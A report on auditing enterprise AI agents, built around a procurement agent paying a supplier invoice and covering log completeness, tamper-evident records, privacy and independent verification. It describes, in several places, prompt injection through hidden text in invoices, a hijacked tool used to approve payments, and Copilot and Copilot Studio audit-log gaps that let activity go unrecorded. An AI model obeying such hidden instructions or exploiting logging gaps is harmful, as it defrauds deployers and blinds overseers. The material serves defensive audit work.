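# Auditing Enterprise AI Agents and the Case for Third-Party Verification

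## AI agents in companies and what it means to audit them

An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model, pursues a task over several steps and acts through software tools, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, update records, change software settings and process invoices. Auditing an agent means gathering evidence of what it did, comparing that evidence with the rules that applied to it, and reporting the result to people who did not observe its actions. The practice borrows most of its vocabulary from financial auditing. Much of the debate concerns how much an auditor can verify without relying on claims made by the company that supplies the agent.

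Agents differ from chatbots mainly because they act. Harm from a chatbot usually comes when a person acts on its text, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast in a survey of 30 prominent products and sets four tests for inclusion. The product must work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, be able to change things as well as read them, and handle instructions that leave the details open. (A tool call is a request to outside software, such as a database query, an email or a payment.) *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for a corporate AI governance layer, argues that reviewing outputs is therefore no longer enough for a company and that somebody has to control actions.

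The line between agents and ordinary automation is blurry. Businesses have long processed invoices with scripts, but a script follows steps that somebody wrote in advance, while an agent chooses its own. Microsoft, for example, describes a Payables Agent that looks for the order behind an invoice even when the invoice carries no unique reference to it, a judgement that a clerk used to make. This flexibility makes agents less repeatable. Six national cyber agencies warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, because of randomness in the model or differences in context. An auditor can rerun last March's script on last March's data to learn what it did, but a rerun agent may not repeat its original actions, so the auditor depends much more on records made at the time.

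Thirteen of the 30 products in the index are enterprise workflow agents, business platforms where staff configure an agent's triggers, permissions and limits. An incoming email or a changed database entry can then start the agent, and on several of these platforms it runs to completion with no person involved.

### One invoice

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, analyse a procurement agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and goods receipts and flags any mismatch as an exception. This comparison, which accountants call a three-way match, is meant to ensure that the company pays only for goods it ordered and received, at the agreed price. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank such an agent high on every dimension of agency, unlike a model that only scores an application for a human to decide. They think such a model needs only a conventional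 model audit.

A company could also let the procurement agent release the payment. Commercial products are already close to this. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents*, Ramp's agents connect each invoice with contracts, purchase orders and approval history, inside a platform that also approves and pays bills.

Suppose a manufacturer orders 1,000 valves at $5 each and its warehouse records 1,000 valves arriving. The supplier emails an invoice charging $8 each. (Sage Intacct uses these two prices as an example in the instructions for its matching software.) The agent reads the invoice, then queries the purchasing system for the order and the warehouse system for the receipt. The quantities agree but the totals differ by $3,000, so the agent raises an exception and sends it to the buyer who placed the order. The buyer confirms that the supplier had announced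 a price rise and approves the difference. The agent checks that the $8,000 total is below its $10,000 payment limit, takes the supplier's bank details from the master file and calls the payment system.

Nothing went wrong there, but to confirm that, an outsider has to collect records from the mail server, the purchasing system, the warehouse system, the bank and the platform the agent runs on. The platform's log may be the only record that links the buyer's approval to the payment.

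Asked how it governs this agent, the manufacturer would probably make claims like these:

- The agent pays only when order, receipt and invoice agree, or when an authorised person has approved the difference.
- It cannot pay more than $10,000 without a second approval.
- It cannot change a supplier's bank details or its own permissions.
- It does not obey instructions hidden in suppliers' documents.
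- The log contains every tool call, and nobody can alter it afterwards.
- The version now running is the version that the company tested.

Any of these can be false while the dashboard looks fine. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a supplier's note with hidden text that makes the agent suppress an exception (prompt injection), a duplicate invoice with a different payee, and an employee who later rewrites the exception log. The cyber agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviewed the agent's permissions only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. The same guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive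 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with letting an agent pay suppliers on its own.

### Who can see what

The vendor is the company that supplies the agent, its model or the platform that runs it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, here the manufacturer. The supplier is the firm that sells the valves. An auditor examines the deployer's claims, and a relying party, such as a customer, insurer, investor or regulator, acts on those claims without having produced them. Financial reporting has nearly the same roles. In the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), management is responsible for the controls over the accounts, independent auditors have their own role, and investors must be able to trust the result.

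An AI agent often has more than one vendor. In HubSpot's Breeze product, HubSpot runs the platform, OpenAI supplies the models, and the business customer fills in templates that define the agent. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product in which neither the platform nor the customer fully sees the other's contribution. The platform company cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model.

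The manufacturer sees its orders, its bank account, the settings it chose and whatever part of the agent's activity the platform displays. It may have no independent way to tell whether the model behind the agent is the one it tested in spring. The vendor can see far more of the software but does not know whether 1,000 valves arrived. An auditor can see what a contract or a law gives it access to.

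The relying party usually sees the least, perhaps a certificate or a web page. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 products, and documented such testing for only three. Security and compliance attestations, such as SOC 2 (an accountant's examination of a service company's controls), were more common. The index drew on public documents and some correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025, so it would miss tests that vendors kept private, though these are little more useful to a relying party than no tests at all.

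### Accountability, auditability and auditing

People use the words "accountability", "auditability" and "auditing" loosely, and *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes them. It starts from what people want to know after something goes wrong, which is what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Accountability is the goal, and it means that somebody can establish compliance and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability, which the paper breaks into five dimensions, is whether a system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from that evidence.

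The order matters because a company cannot make an event auditable after it has happened. The rule required an authorised buyer to approve the $3,000 difference. If the manufacturer's platform logged that someone approved it, but not who, an auditor could not determine from that log whether the payment complied. Nian and colleagues count "undecidable" as a third possible outcome of a policy check, alongside compliance and violation.

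Responsibility can also be hard to assign. The cyber agencies describe a hypothetical payment approval that passes through separate planning, retrieval and execution agents, each with a narrow job. The outcome is wrong, the logs are fragmented, and investigators cannot tell which component or design choice caused the error.

Monitoring and observability are older ideas that serve whoever operates the system. Monitoring means watching an agent as it runs to catch or stop trouble. Observability is the ability to work out what is happening inside running software from the signals it emits, and *AGL-1* notes that it has traditionally covered the health of infrastructure and applications. A dashboard might show that the payment call succeeded in a fifth of a second, but not whether the buyer had authority to approve the payment.

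Nian and colleagues argue that companies need audit records even if they have good tracing tools and block bad actions. They point out that dashboards can leave out approvals, caller identities and any protection of the record, and that an action a filter allowed still needs a trace. That seems right, though tracing, blocking and auditing are less separate in practice, since one well-built log can serve the engineers, the alarm system and the auditor. Auditing differs in that an outsider reads the log and needs to be given good reason to trust it, which engineers usually have for their own logs.

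### Three meanings of "without vendor access"

Discussions of third-party auditing often focus on whether an outsider can check an agent "without vendor access", a phrase that covers three quite different situations.

An auditor can work without the vendor's cooperation, using the deployer's records and tests that anyone could run. The manufacturer that deployed the procurement agent has its own bank statements, purchase orders and warehouse records, so an auditor can recompute the three-way match for every payment in the year without contacting the vendor. The auditor cannot recover anything this way that only the vendor stored.

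Auditing an agent independently of its vendor can also mean not trusting the vendor's records. Even if the vendor hands over a complete export of the agent's activity, someone with administrator rights could have edited it. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat how much an auditor sees and whether someone could have fabricated it as separate questions, so even a full view of a system's internals doesn't rule out fabrication. One remedy is a log with digital signatures, which a third party can verify without relying on the system that produced it. But someone, often the vendor, has to build in the signing beforehand, so the auditor may still need quite a lot of cooperation from the vendor.

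Finally, it can mean without access to the vendor's model and systems, such as the model's internal parameters or the company's own development and test environments. Some claims hardly require such access. An auditor can use records to check whether the agent paid $8,000 against a valid approval. It is harder to check whether the agent would resist every hidden instruction a supplier might write, because outside tests cover only the attacks somebody thought to try. *Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural testing can verify, measures this problem as the gap between the access implicitly required by the evidence a governance rule accepts and the access an independent verifier can get. It bases the latter on what evaluators such as the UK's AI security institute and the research group METR could routinely obtain under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

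### Policy, design and operation

A control is a rule or mechanism meant to prevent or detect an unwanted action. The manufacturer's $10,000 limit is a control, and an auditor could check it at three levels.

An auditor can confirm in five minutes that a company has a written policy requiring a second approval for larger payments, but the document doesn't show that the policy is followed.

Checking the design means asking whether the control would work if it ran as intended. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, a cleverly worded invoice might lead the model to ignore it. A payment system that blocks the call until a second approval arrives is much harder to bypass. The auditor would still look for ways around it, such as a supplier splitting an $18,000 bill into two invoices of $9,000.

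Checking a control's operation means establishing that it worked throughout a period. The auditor needs a complete list of the year's payments above the limit and evidence that each was approved beforehand, including any made while the check was switched off, for example by an engineer clearing a backlog. This is the demanding part of auditing agents because the model, instructions and connected tools can all change during the year, so a successful test in January is weak evidence that the control worked in the autumn.

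Financial auditors already work at the two harder levels. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Under the report wording in its *AS 2201 ARM Amendment*, auditors confirm that their audit included testing "the design and operating effectiveness of internal control". Public information about agents is mostly at the policy level. Half of the products in the index refer to a published safety framework, but 25 of the 30 disclose no internal safety results. HubSpot names the firm that ran a penetration test (a simulated attack) on Breeze, but doesn't give the method or findings.

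### Four positions

People disagree about what outsiders should be able to demand beyond this. Some argue that outsiders must be able to verify an agent's records by technical means that do not depend on trusting the vendor. Others argue that the established methods of financial and IT audit, such as testing controls and examining transactions, can extend to agents. Those who worry most about the model itself argue that auditors need access inside the vendor, because records and outside tests cannot support the strongest claims about safety. Still others would rely mainly on companies' internal controls, with outside assurance that companies buy voluntarily when customers, insurers or investors ask for it.

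## What a record must contain before an agent can be audited

The four positions differ on who should examine an agent's records and how far to trust them, but all depend on the records containing the information an auditor needs. If the manufacturer's platform never logged the buyer's approval of the $3,000 difference, a digital signature on the log doesn't help, and neither does an accountant's sample or an inspector stationed at the vendor.

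Nian and colleagues derive what a record must contain from the finding an auditor hopes to write. The finding has five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where *s* is the action under audit, such as the $8,000 payment, *c* is the context in which it happened, and *ν* is the verdict under a stated policy, either "comply" or "violate". The person or component responsible, or a chain of them, is *r*, and *σ* is whatever protects the supporting record from alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the system, which gives five dimensions of auditability with two measures each.

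| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | *Action coverage rate*: share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record at all. *Record fidelity*: average share of the necessary fields that survive, counting only actions that appear |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | *Phase coverage*: share of phases, such as approval or retry, that are visible. *Gap burden*: total size of the invisible phases, in steps or in time |
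| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | *Policy decidability rate*: share of rules that the record can settle. *Detection latency*: time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | *Attribution completeness*: share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them. *Chain depth*: average number of links recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | *Integrity strength*: a scale from 0 to 3. *Verification cost*: time needed to check the whole record |

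Lifecycle coverage is the least familiar of these. In the paper's example, an agent looks up customer records and sends an email. The log accurately shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier email, that the agent tried again with different wording, or that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor with that log can't tell whether the agent was never blocked or kept trying until an email was allowed.

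On the integrity scale, level 0 means that anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. A level 1 log accepts additions but no deletions or reordering, level 2 links the entries with hashes so that a change breaks the chain, and level 3 adds signatures that a third party can check. Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the foundation, since a forged log could score well on everything else. Signing an old log doesn't show whether anyone changed it before it was signed.

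A system counts as auditable when seven of the ten measures reach thresholds that suit the deployment. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, have no threshold because they describe how slow or laborious an audit is. The paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and a company that chose its own could pass by setting them low. The paper also argues only informally that five dimensions are enough, for example by noting that detection latency already covers timeliness.

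### Ten actions and a missing approval

To illustrate the measures, suppose the valve payment involved ten policy-relevant actions and an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each one: who or what acted, which tool it used, the inputs, the result and the time. The log leaves out approvals altogether because buyers give them by email. It also omits the inputs and results of database queries, perhaps because an engineer wanted to keep business data out of it.

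| | Action | Fields in the log (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the supplier's invoice | 5 |
| 2 | Query the purchasing system for the order | 3 |
| 3 | Query the warehouse system for the receipt | 3 |
| 4 | Compare the three documents | 5 |
| 5 | Send the exception to the buyer | 5 |
| 6 | Buyer approves the difference | 0 |
| 7 | Check the total against the payment limit | 5 |
| 8 | Look up the supplier's bank details | 3 |
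| 9 | Pay $8,000 | 5 |
| 10 | Post the payment to the accounts | 5 |

Nine of the ten actions appear in the log, so the action coverage rate is 0.9. Of those nine, six have all their fields and three have 60% of them, so record fidelity is (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.6) / 9, or about 0.87. If the steps form five phases (matching, exception, approval, payment and posting), the log covers four, so phase coverage is 0.8. The gap burden is one step. Measured in time, it might be two days, if the buyer took that long to reply.

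These look like decent scores. Now take four of the manufacturer's rules:

- The agent must not pay more than $10,000 without a second approval. The log shows a payment of $8,000, so the agent complied.
- It must not pay for more units than the warehouse received. The comparison in action 4 contains both quantities, so the agent complied.
- It must pay only into the bank account on file. The log contains the account that received the money but not the one that the lookup returned, and somebody may have edited the master file since. The log can't settle this.
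- When prices differ, it must pay only after an authorised buyer has approved. The log can't settle this either.

The policy decidability rate is therefore 0.5. For the last rule, the log shows that an exception went to the buyer and a payment followed two days later. That record is equally consistent with a proper approval, a timeout that released the payment automatically, and an agent that obeyed a hidden instruction in the invoice.

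Nian and colleagues generalise this in a proposition. Every machine-checkable rule requires certain fields, and if one of them is absent from every recorded step that could have supplied it, the outcome is "undecidable". The proof is short because they define a rule as decidable only if the record supplies all of its required fields, and they say the result isn't deep. It matters because the defect is in the format of the log, so logging more events in the same format wouldn't fix it. If the manufacturer made 600 payments that year on invoices with a price difference, an auditor couldn't use the log to check whether any of them complied with the approval rule.

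Read literally, the proposition is slightly too strong. It implies that the $10,000 rule is undecidable for the valve payment too, because a second approval is one of the fields the rule requires and this log has no approvals. But the valve payment was only $8,000, so it complies with the rule without a second approval. The fields an auditor needs depend on what happened in each case, so a list of requirements should specify which fields are needed in which cases.

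Record fidelity can also rise when a log leaves actions out. If the log had omitted the three database queries, fidelity would have risen to a perfect 1.0 while coverage fell to 0.6. A vendor that advertises one of these numbers should have to report the other.

### How an auditor can tell that something is missing

The figures above came from comparing the log with a list of all ten actions. An auditor normally has only the log, which contains nine entries and no sign that one is missing. The total number of actions, which is the denominator of the coverage rate, has to come from another source. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phases, since their measure can't by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that systems might log the start and end of each phase, but they leave the problem open.

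Protecting a record better doesn't make it complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that "Integrity is not coverage" and support this with measurements by Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure and tested their audit protocol on its own published records. Certisyn keeps a register of digests of public web addresses, where a digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the content changes. The register held 3,413 addresses, observed 4,734 times. Certisyn had to exclude 82 of the addresses because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 cases the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit for a single read, and in the other eight it had cut off compressed content that then expanded past the limit. A digest of such a page is mathematically correct, and Certisyn could have signed it and had it witnessed, but it is evidence about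 only the first eight megabytes.

Certisyn also found 298 pages whose digest had changed between observations. The byte count was the same in 294 of them, so a simpler check that compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change.

The figures come from a company describing its own product and cover web pages rather than agent logs, so the 82 exclusions don't show how often agents' records are cut short. But agent records could be cut short in the same way. An agent platform might store only the first part of a long contract, or export only the first 10,000 rows of a payment log, and then apply a valid signature to the incomplete record.

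The remedy that Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt from Certisyn is a declared-scope rule. Every record on which the auditor's opinion depends has to state three things:

- whether the observation that produced it ran to completion
- the population it came from
- what it leaves out, with a reason for each kind of exclusion

For the procurement agent, a declaration might state that the export includes all payment calls from 1 January to 31 December, except 14 calls on 3 March when the logging service was down. If a record has no such declaration, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed, however strong the record's cryptographic protection. The final report gives the share of important records that carry a declaration. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep completeness separate from their grade for evidence because a record can be complete but tampered with, or incomplete but attested by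 protected hardware.

A declaration is still only a claim, but it gives the auditor something definite to test. For payments, the test is straightforward because the bank's statement lists every payment, whether or not the agent's platform logged it. There may be no such outside list for emails sent or files read. *EIO-Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation format in which each record must state what the evaluation could not capture, using a fixed catalogue of 48 limitations. A fixed catalogue lets software process the statements, but it can't include a limitation nobody foresaw.

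In *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge completeness by which records were due. The assessor first fixes the action under review, the components and stages in scope, a cutoff date and a list of record obligations. Unlike the simpler proposition, this approach lets events determine which obligations apply. For example, an approval must be recorded if an invoice's price differs from the order, but not if the invoice and order match. A payment that the system refused needs no bank confirmation.

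The assessor then reports one of three results. Coverage is "complete within scope" if the assessor can justify the list of due records and has an acceptable record for each. It is "incomplete" if a particular record was due and the assessor has good reason to believe no acceptable version exists anywhere in the relevant archive. Otherwise it is "unknown". A search that finds nothing normally yields "unknown", since the approval email may be in a mailbox nobody searched. Wu and colleagues also forbid inferring from a missing record that the event never happened and that no record was therefore due.

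The demonstration uses only invented cases about disabling a service account, so there is no evidence yet of how much work the method takes on a real system. The result also depends on the list of obligations. If the manufacturer's list omits approvals, an assessor could correctly report complete coverage for a log that records no approvals.

### What the experiments show

A company can inspect an agent's code and settings before deployment, intercept its actions while it runs, or reconstruct events afterwards from the surviving records. Nian and colleagues argue that it needs to do all three, because it can't tell from the code what a running agent will do and can't later recover fields that nobody logged. They support each method with one body of evidence.

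*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that inspects Python code and configuration files using 57 rules. On the paper's own benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, the scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms, while the general-purpose scanner Semgrep found ten. Run on six open-source agent projects, *Agent Audit*'s scanner produced 617 security findings. It rated 269 of these as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tool functions that accept the model's output without checking it. The scanner doesn't follow data from one function into another, and it doesn't run the agent.

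The 617 findings are weak evidence about auditability. They count suspected security flaws, which Nian and colleagues openly use as a proxy, reasoning that a system with unchecked tool inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible as a tendency, but a tool's security doesn't determine whether it keeps good logs. The count may also be inflated. When the same group scanned the assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, automatic triage classified 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison, also found many false positives among the scanner's results. And several of the six projects are research code, including a simulation of human behaviour and a benchmark for machine-learning experiments, which nobody would expect to keep business-grade records.

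The evidence on interception is better. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a gate that sits between the model's decision to call a tool and the call itself. It extracts the text from the call's arguments, checks it for signs of danger, applies the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. It records each decision in a signed and hash-chained log with the tool's name, full arguments, output and time. The gate blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test set before they had any effect, and it wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this delay, because a model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

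This largely answers the objection that good records slow agents down, although the timing excludes any wait for a person to decide. The evidence on security is weaker, because the researchers picked the 48 attacks by hand. Even if the attacks were a random sample of real ones, a gate that let through 6% of attacks would have about a one in 20 chance of stopping all 48. With a false positive rate of 1.2%, an agent making 10,000 calls a day would also have about 120 harmless ones stopped. Aegis records which agent made a call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

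The third experiment deals with lost logs. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider a document that several agents write together and somebody then pastes into an email, losing the record of who wrote what. Their method gives each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

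With four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87% of the text's tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all identifiers from transcripts of failed tasks, the method correctly identified the agent at fault in only 21.5 to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0 to 4.2% for the alternatives. Even 24.5% is hardly accurate enough for a manager to discipline a supplier based on the result.

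The method also assumes that the agents are honest and the auditor is trusted, and it has to alter the model's word probabilities during generation. A deployer that rents a model through a vendor's interface may need the vendor's help to do this. More importantly for the valve payment, the method can suggest which agent wrote a sentence but can't show whether a buyer approved $3,000. Nian and colleagues say that this kind of recovery doesn't check policies or repair altered records.

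All three experiments use the group's own tools on open-source or laboratory systems, and no one has yet audited a deployed agent on all five dimensions. The framework is also limited to rules that software can check, so these records can't show whether an agent followed an ordinary business rule such as "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer." Still, the Aegis result makes it hard for a vendor to argue that adequate logs are technically infeasible. A vendor could at least fill in the short "Auditability Card" that the paper proposes, which has one question for each dimension and a sixth on what happens when logs are missing. According to the sample card for Aegis, the gate doesn't cover delegation chains and can't recover lost records.

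### Which agent was it, and who keeps the record?

A log could satisfy all five dimensions and still omit something the manufacturer cares about. Suppose a software update in June gives the procurement agent a tool for editing supplier records, but the agent doesn't use it until October. A perfect log of actions would contain nothing unusual for four months, even though the claim that the agent cannot change bank details became false in June.

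Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, sets three requirements. *Capability integrity* ties the agent's identity to its model and all its tools, so that any change invalidates its credentials until a person or organisation reauthorises it. *Behavioural verifiability* means someone else can confirm that the declared model did the work. *Interaction auditability* means keeping tamper-evident records of the agent's dealings with people and other agents, sufficient to reconstruct events. Most of what Nian and colleagues ask for falls under interaction auditability. The other two requirements concern the identity of the system that acted, and correspond to the manufacturer's claim that the version now running is the one it tested.

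Zhou lists 12 attacks and counts how many succeed when a requirement is absent. Six succeed without capability integrity, three without behavioural verifiability, and four without interaction auditability. None succeeds when all three are in place. Because Zhou chose the attacks, this result shows that each requirement stops some attacks the other two miss, but not that the three together are sufficient. The agent's identity includes a hash of the source code for open-source tools, but only a hash of the public description, such as the name, version and interface, for closed-source tools. The vendor of a closed-source tool could therefore change its code without changing the description, and the agent's credentials would stay valid.

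No company can meet these requirements alone. The agent's developer has to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. Some developers also log the agent's written reasoning, though its value as evidence is disputed. The deployer has to configure that logging for its business, protect the log and set up alerts. When agents from several companies pass tasks to one another, the operator of the software that coordinates them (the orchestration layer) has to keep their separate logs consistent.

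Zhou's requirements fit this division of labour unevenly. The deployer is responsible for re-authorising an agent after a new tool appears, but only the tool's maker can supply a trustworthy fingerprint of its code. The deployer can switch on a field that the developer built, but it can't use settings to add one that the platform lacks, such as a field for who approved an exception. Deployers should therefore check which fields the platform supports before signing the contract.

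### Full records and privacy

The reasons given so far all favour recording more, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need for their purpose. Even the record of the valve payment includes the buyer's name, the times the buyer was working, and perhaps the bank details of a supplier who trades under a personal name. An agent that answers customers' questions or handles sick notes collects far more personal data. Logs built to resist deletion make compliance harder, since people sometimes have a legal right to have their data erased.

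Nian and colleagues list redaction, encryption, restricted access and hashed summaries as possible remedies, but acknowledge that they have not established which of these preserve enough detail for an audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend making only the records on which an audit opinion will rest tamper-evident, rather than everything the agent does. This is sensible advice for a planned annual audit, but it may fail after an unexpected incident, because the record that matters may be one that nobody had marked as important.

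The proposition about missing fields suggests a more systematic way to choose what to log. The company can write down its rules, list the fields that each rule requires in each branch, and log those. To check the approval rule, an auditor needs an identifier for the approver, evidence that this person had authority at the time, the invoice number, the amount and the time of approval. The auditor doesn't need the text of the buyer's email. The identifier can be a staff number, with the matching names kept in a separate, more tightly controlled system. However, a log designed around the current rules may lack information that auditors need in later years.

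Another approach keeps the personal data out of the log and stores only a cryptographic commitment to it, which an auditor can later check against the original. Zhou's ledger works this way. The company can hold the originals elsewhere under strict access and delete them when the law requires. But a commitment contains no readable approver or amount, so once the original is deleted, the auditor can no longer check whether the policy was followed, even though every signature still verifies. A plain hash also protects data such as bank account numbers poorly, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. The system has to mix in a random secret value before hashing.

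The full version of Zhou's scheme adds selective disclosure, which lets an agent prove that its certificate is valid and that particular statements about it are true without revealing the rest, such as which proprietary tools it uses. Verification takes 13.8 milliseconds, compared with about 0.1 for the basic version, but that is still fast enough for a payment. This covers only the agent's credentials, however, and a company would need something similar for the contents of its logs.

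*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out that a redacted record can pass a signature check even though the reader lacks the fields needed to rebuild the signed record. The signature then authenticates a fingerprint, and the reader cannot confirm that the visible text belongs to it. The paper recommends that every verification result state which object was checked and under which disclosure rules. Without those details, "signature valid" on a redacted payment log could mean very little to the manufacturer's customers.

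## The case that outsiders must be able to check without trusting the vendor

Even a complete record helps the manufacturer's customers only if they have a reason to believe it. One group of writers, several of whom build the tools they recommend, thinks that the vendor's word should not be that reason. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A claim that an agent is governed is a claim about what the agent did and which limits held.
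2. The usual evidence for such a claim comes from a party with an interest in the answer.
3. Other people bear much of the loss if the claim is false.
4. A claim that nobody else can check adds little to the vendor's word.
5. So governance that other people rely on must produce evidence that a third party can verify.

Aaraj (2026), who runs the Technology Innovation Institute, gives the example in *Technology Innovation Institute* of a finance agent that updates supplier records and routes payments. Company policy may restrict the agent to approved records and tools, but Aaraj writes, "The policy is not evidence that any of that happened." Aaraj wants to know which model was running, whether it was the approved version, whether the required approvals came before the payment, and whether an auditor, regulator or business partner can confirm the answers. Nashawaty (2026), in *AI governance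 shifts toward provable control*, adds that a company increasingly has to prove what an agent was authorised to do, including after it hands part of a task to another agent.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) observes that commercial monitoring products collect their traces from inside the agent or from the operator's infrastructure. A hidden instruction that takes over the agent may also take over the code that writes the trace, even if the operator is honest. A dishonest operator could also rewrite the traces before the client sees them. *KYA* (2026) similarly calls the audit logs of existing platforms "operator-internal", meaning they record who changed a setting but give an outsider nothing to verify. *KYA*'s own first version has much the same limitation, since only the operator can verify its output. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed protected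 records against undetected changes.

Figuera proposes the principle behind notaries and court reporters, that the record should be written by someone who was present at the event but is independent of the person acting. For an AI agent, this is the service it calls. The manufacturer's bank would sign a receipt for the $8,000 payment with a key that neither the manufacturer nor the vendor holds. Figuera asks that nobody running the agent be able to forge such a record, and that the agent's owner be able to verify it without help and retrieve it even when the agent is down or compromised. The companies that store the record should not be able to read it.

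In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that if people have a right to see the data that others hold about them, they should have an equal right to a complete and verifiable record of what agents did on their behalf. But Zhang claims this right only for individuals on their own hardware, so it doesn't cover the manufacturer's insurer.

The insurer's claim to evidence has to rest on the third premise, about who bears the loss. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) says that many technology contracts make the customer responsible for legal compliance, although the supplier largely controls whether the agent behaves. That explains why the manufacturer should be able to check the vendor. The same reasoning applies to the insurer, because it relies on the manufacturer, which also has an interest in the answer. Figuera's design serves the insurer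 less well than the manufacturer, because it encrypts each receipt to the agent's owner, so the insurer would see only what the manufacturer chose to share. Figuera sketches a version that a regulator could also decrypt, but hasn't built it.

### Copilot's missing file names

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarise a company's documents. Microsoft tells customers that its system automatically logs Copilot activity once they turn on auditing. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who was testing a product for the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes used a file without the audit log recording it. He could reproduce the fault by asking Copilot for a summary that did not link to the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way.

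Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives Korman's account of Microsoft's response. Korman reported the fault immediately, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August Microsoft said a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It declined to assign a CVE (a public reference number for a security flaw) because customers did not need to do anything to receive the fix. When Korman objected that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". On 14 August it told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already pointed out the logging errors at a security conference in August 2024.

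heise online's headline claim that Copilot falsifies the logs seems too strong, since nobody has shown that Microsoft altered an entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap as an audit event without the file's name, and reports that the names appeared in its own test after the fix. None of the three accounts identifies a customer who suffered a loss.

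The case still supports the second premise, because Microsoft produced the log and decided both how serious the fault was and whether to tell customers. But the case is poor evidence for signing logs, since a signature can't supply a missing file name. Figuera's independent witness wouldn't have been available either, since the files were in SharePoint, which is also a Microsoft product. Someone outside Microsoft found the fault because they knew what Copilot had read and compared that with the log.

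A second case, in Microsoft's tool for building agents, was discovered in the same way. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of event were missing from the tool's log. Researchers found the gaps by creating a test agent, changing its settings, waiting 24 hours and comparing the log with Microsoft's published list of logged events. Someone with editing rights could have removed the agent's login requirement, switched off the logging of its conversations and published the result without leaving an audit record of the changes. Microsoft fixed the logging by October 2025, but in later tests two of the four events appeared only occasionally or not at all. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

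Datadog sells software that analyses such logs, so both companies have an interest in the answer. A customer can't tell which is right by reading the log, but can repeat the test.

### Do contracts, liability and reputation do the job?

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. People rely on many claims they can't check because whoever makes the claim would suffer if it were false. A vendor that gives a warranty stands to lose money if the product falls short, and one that wants its contracts renewed has reason to be careful.

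Vendors' contracts don't put much money behind it at present. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with those for ordinary online software, using data from the contract-rating company TermScout:

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
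| Vendor commits to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

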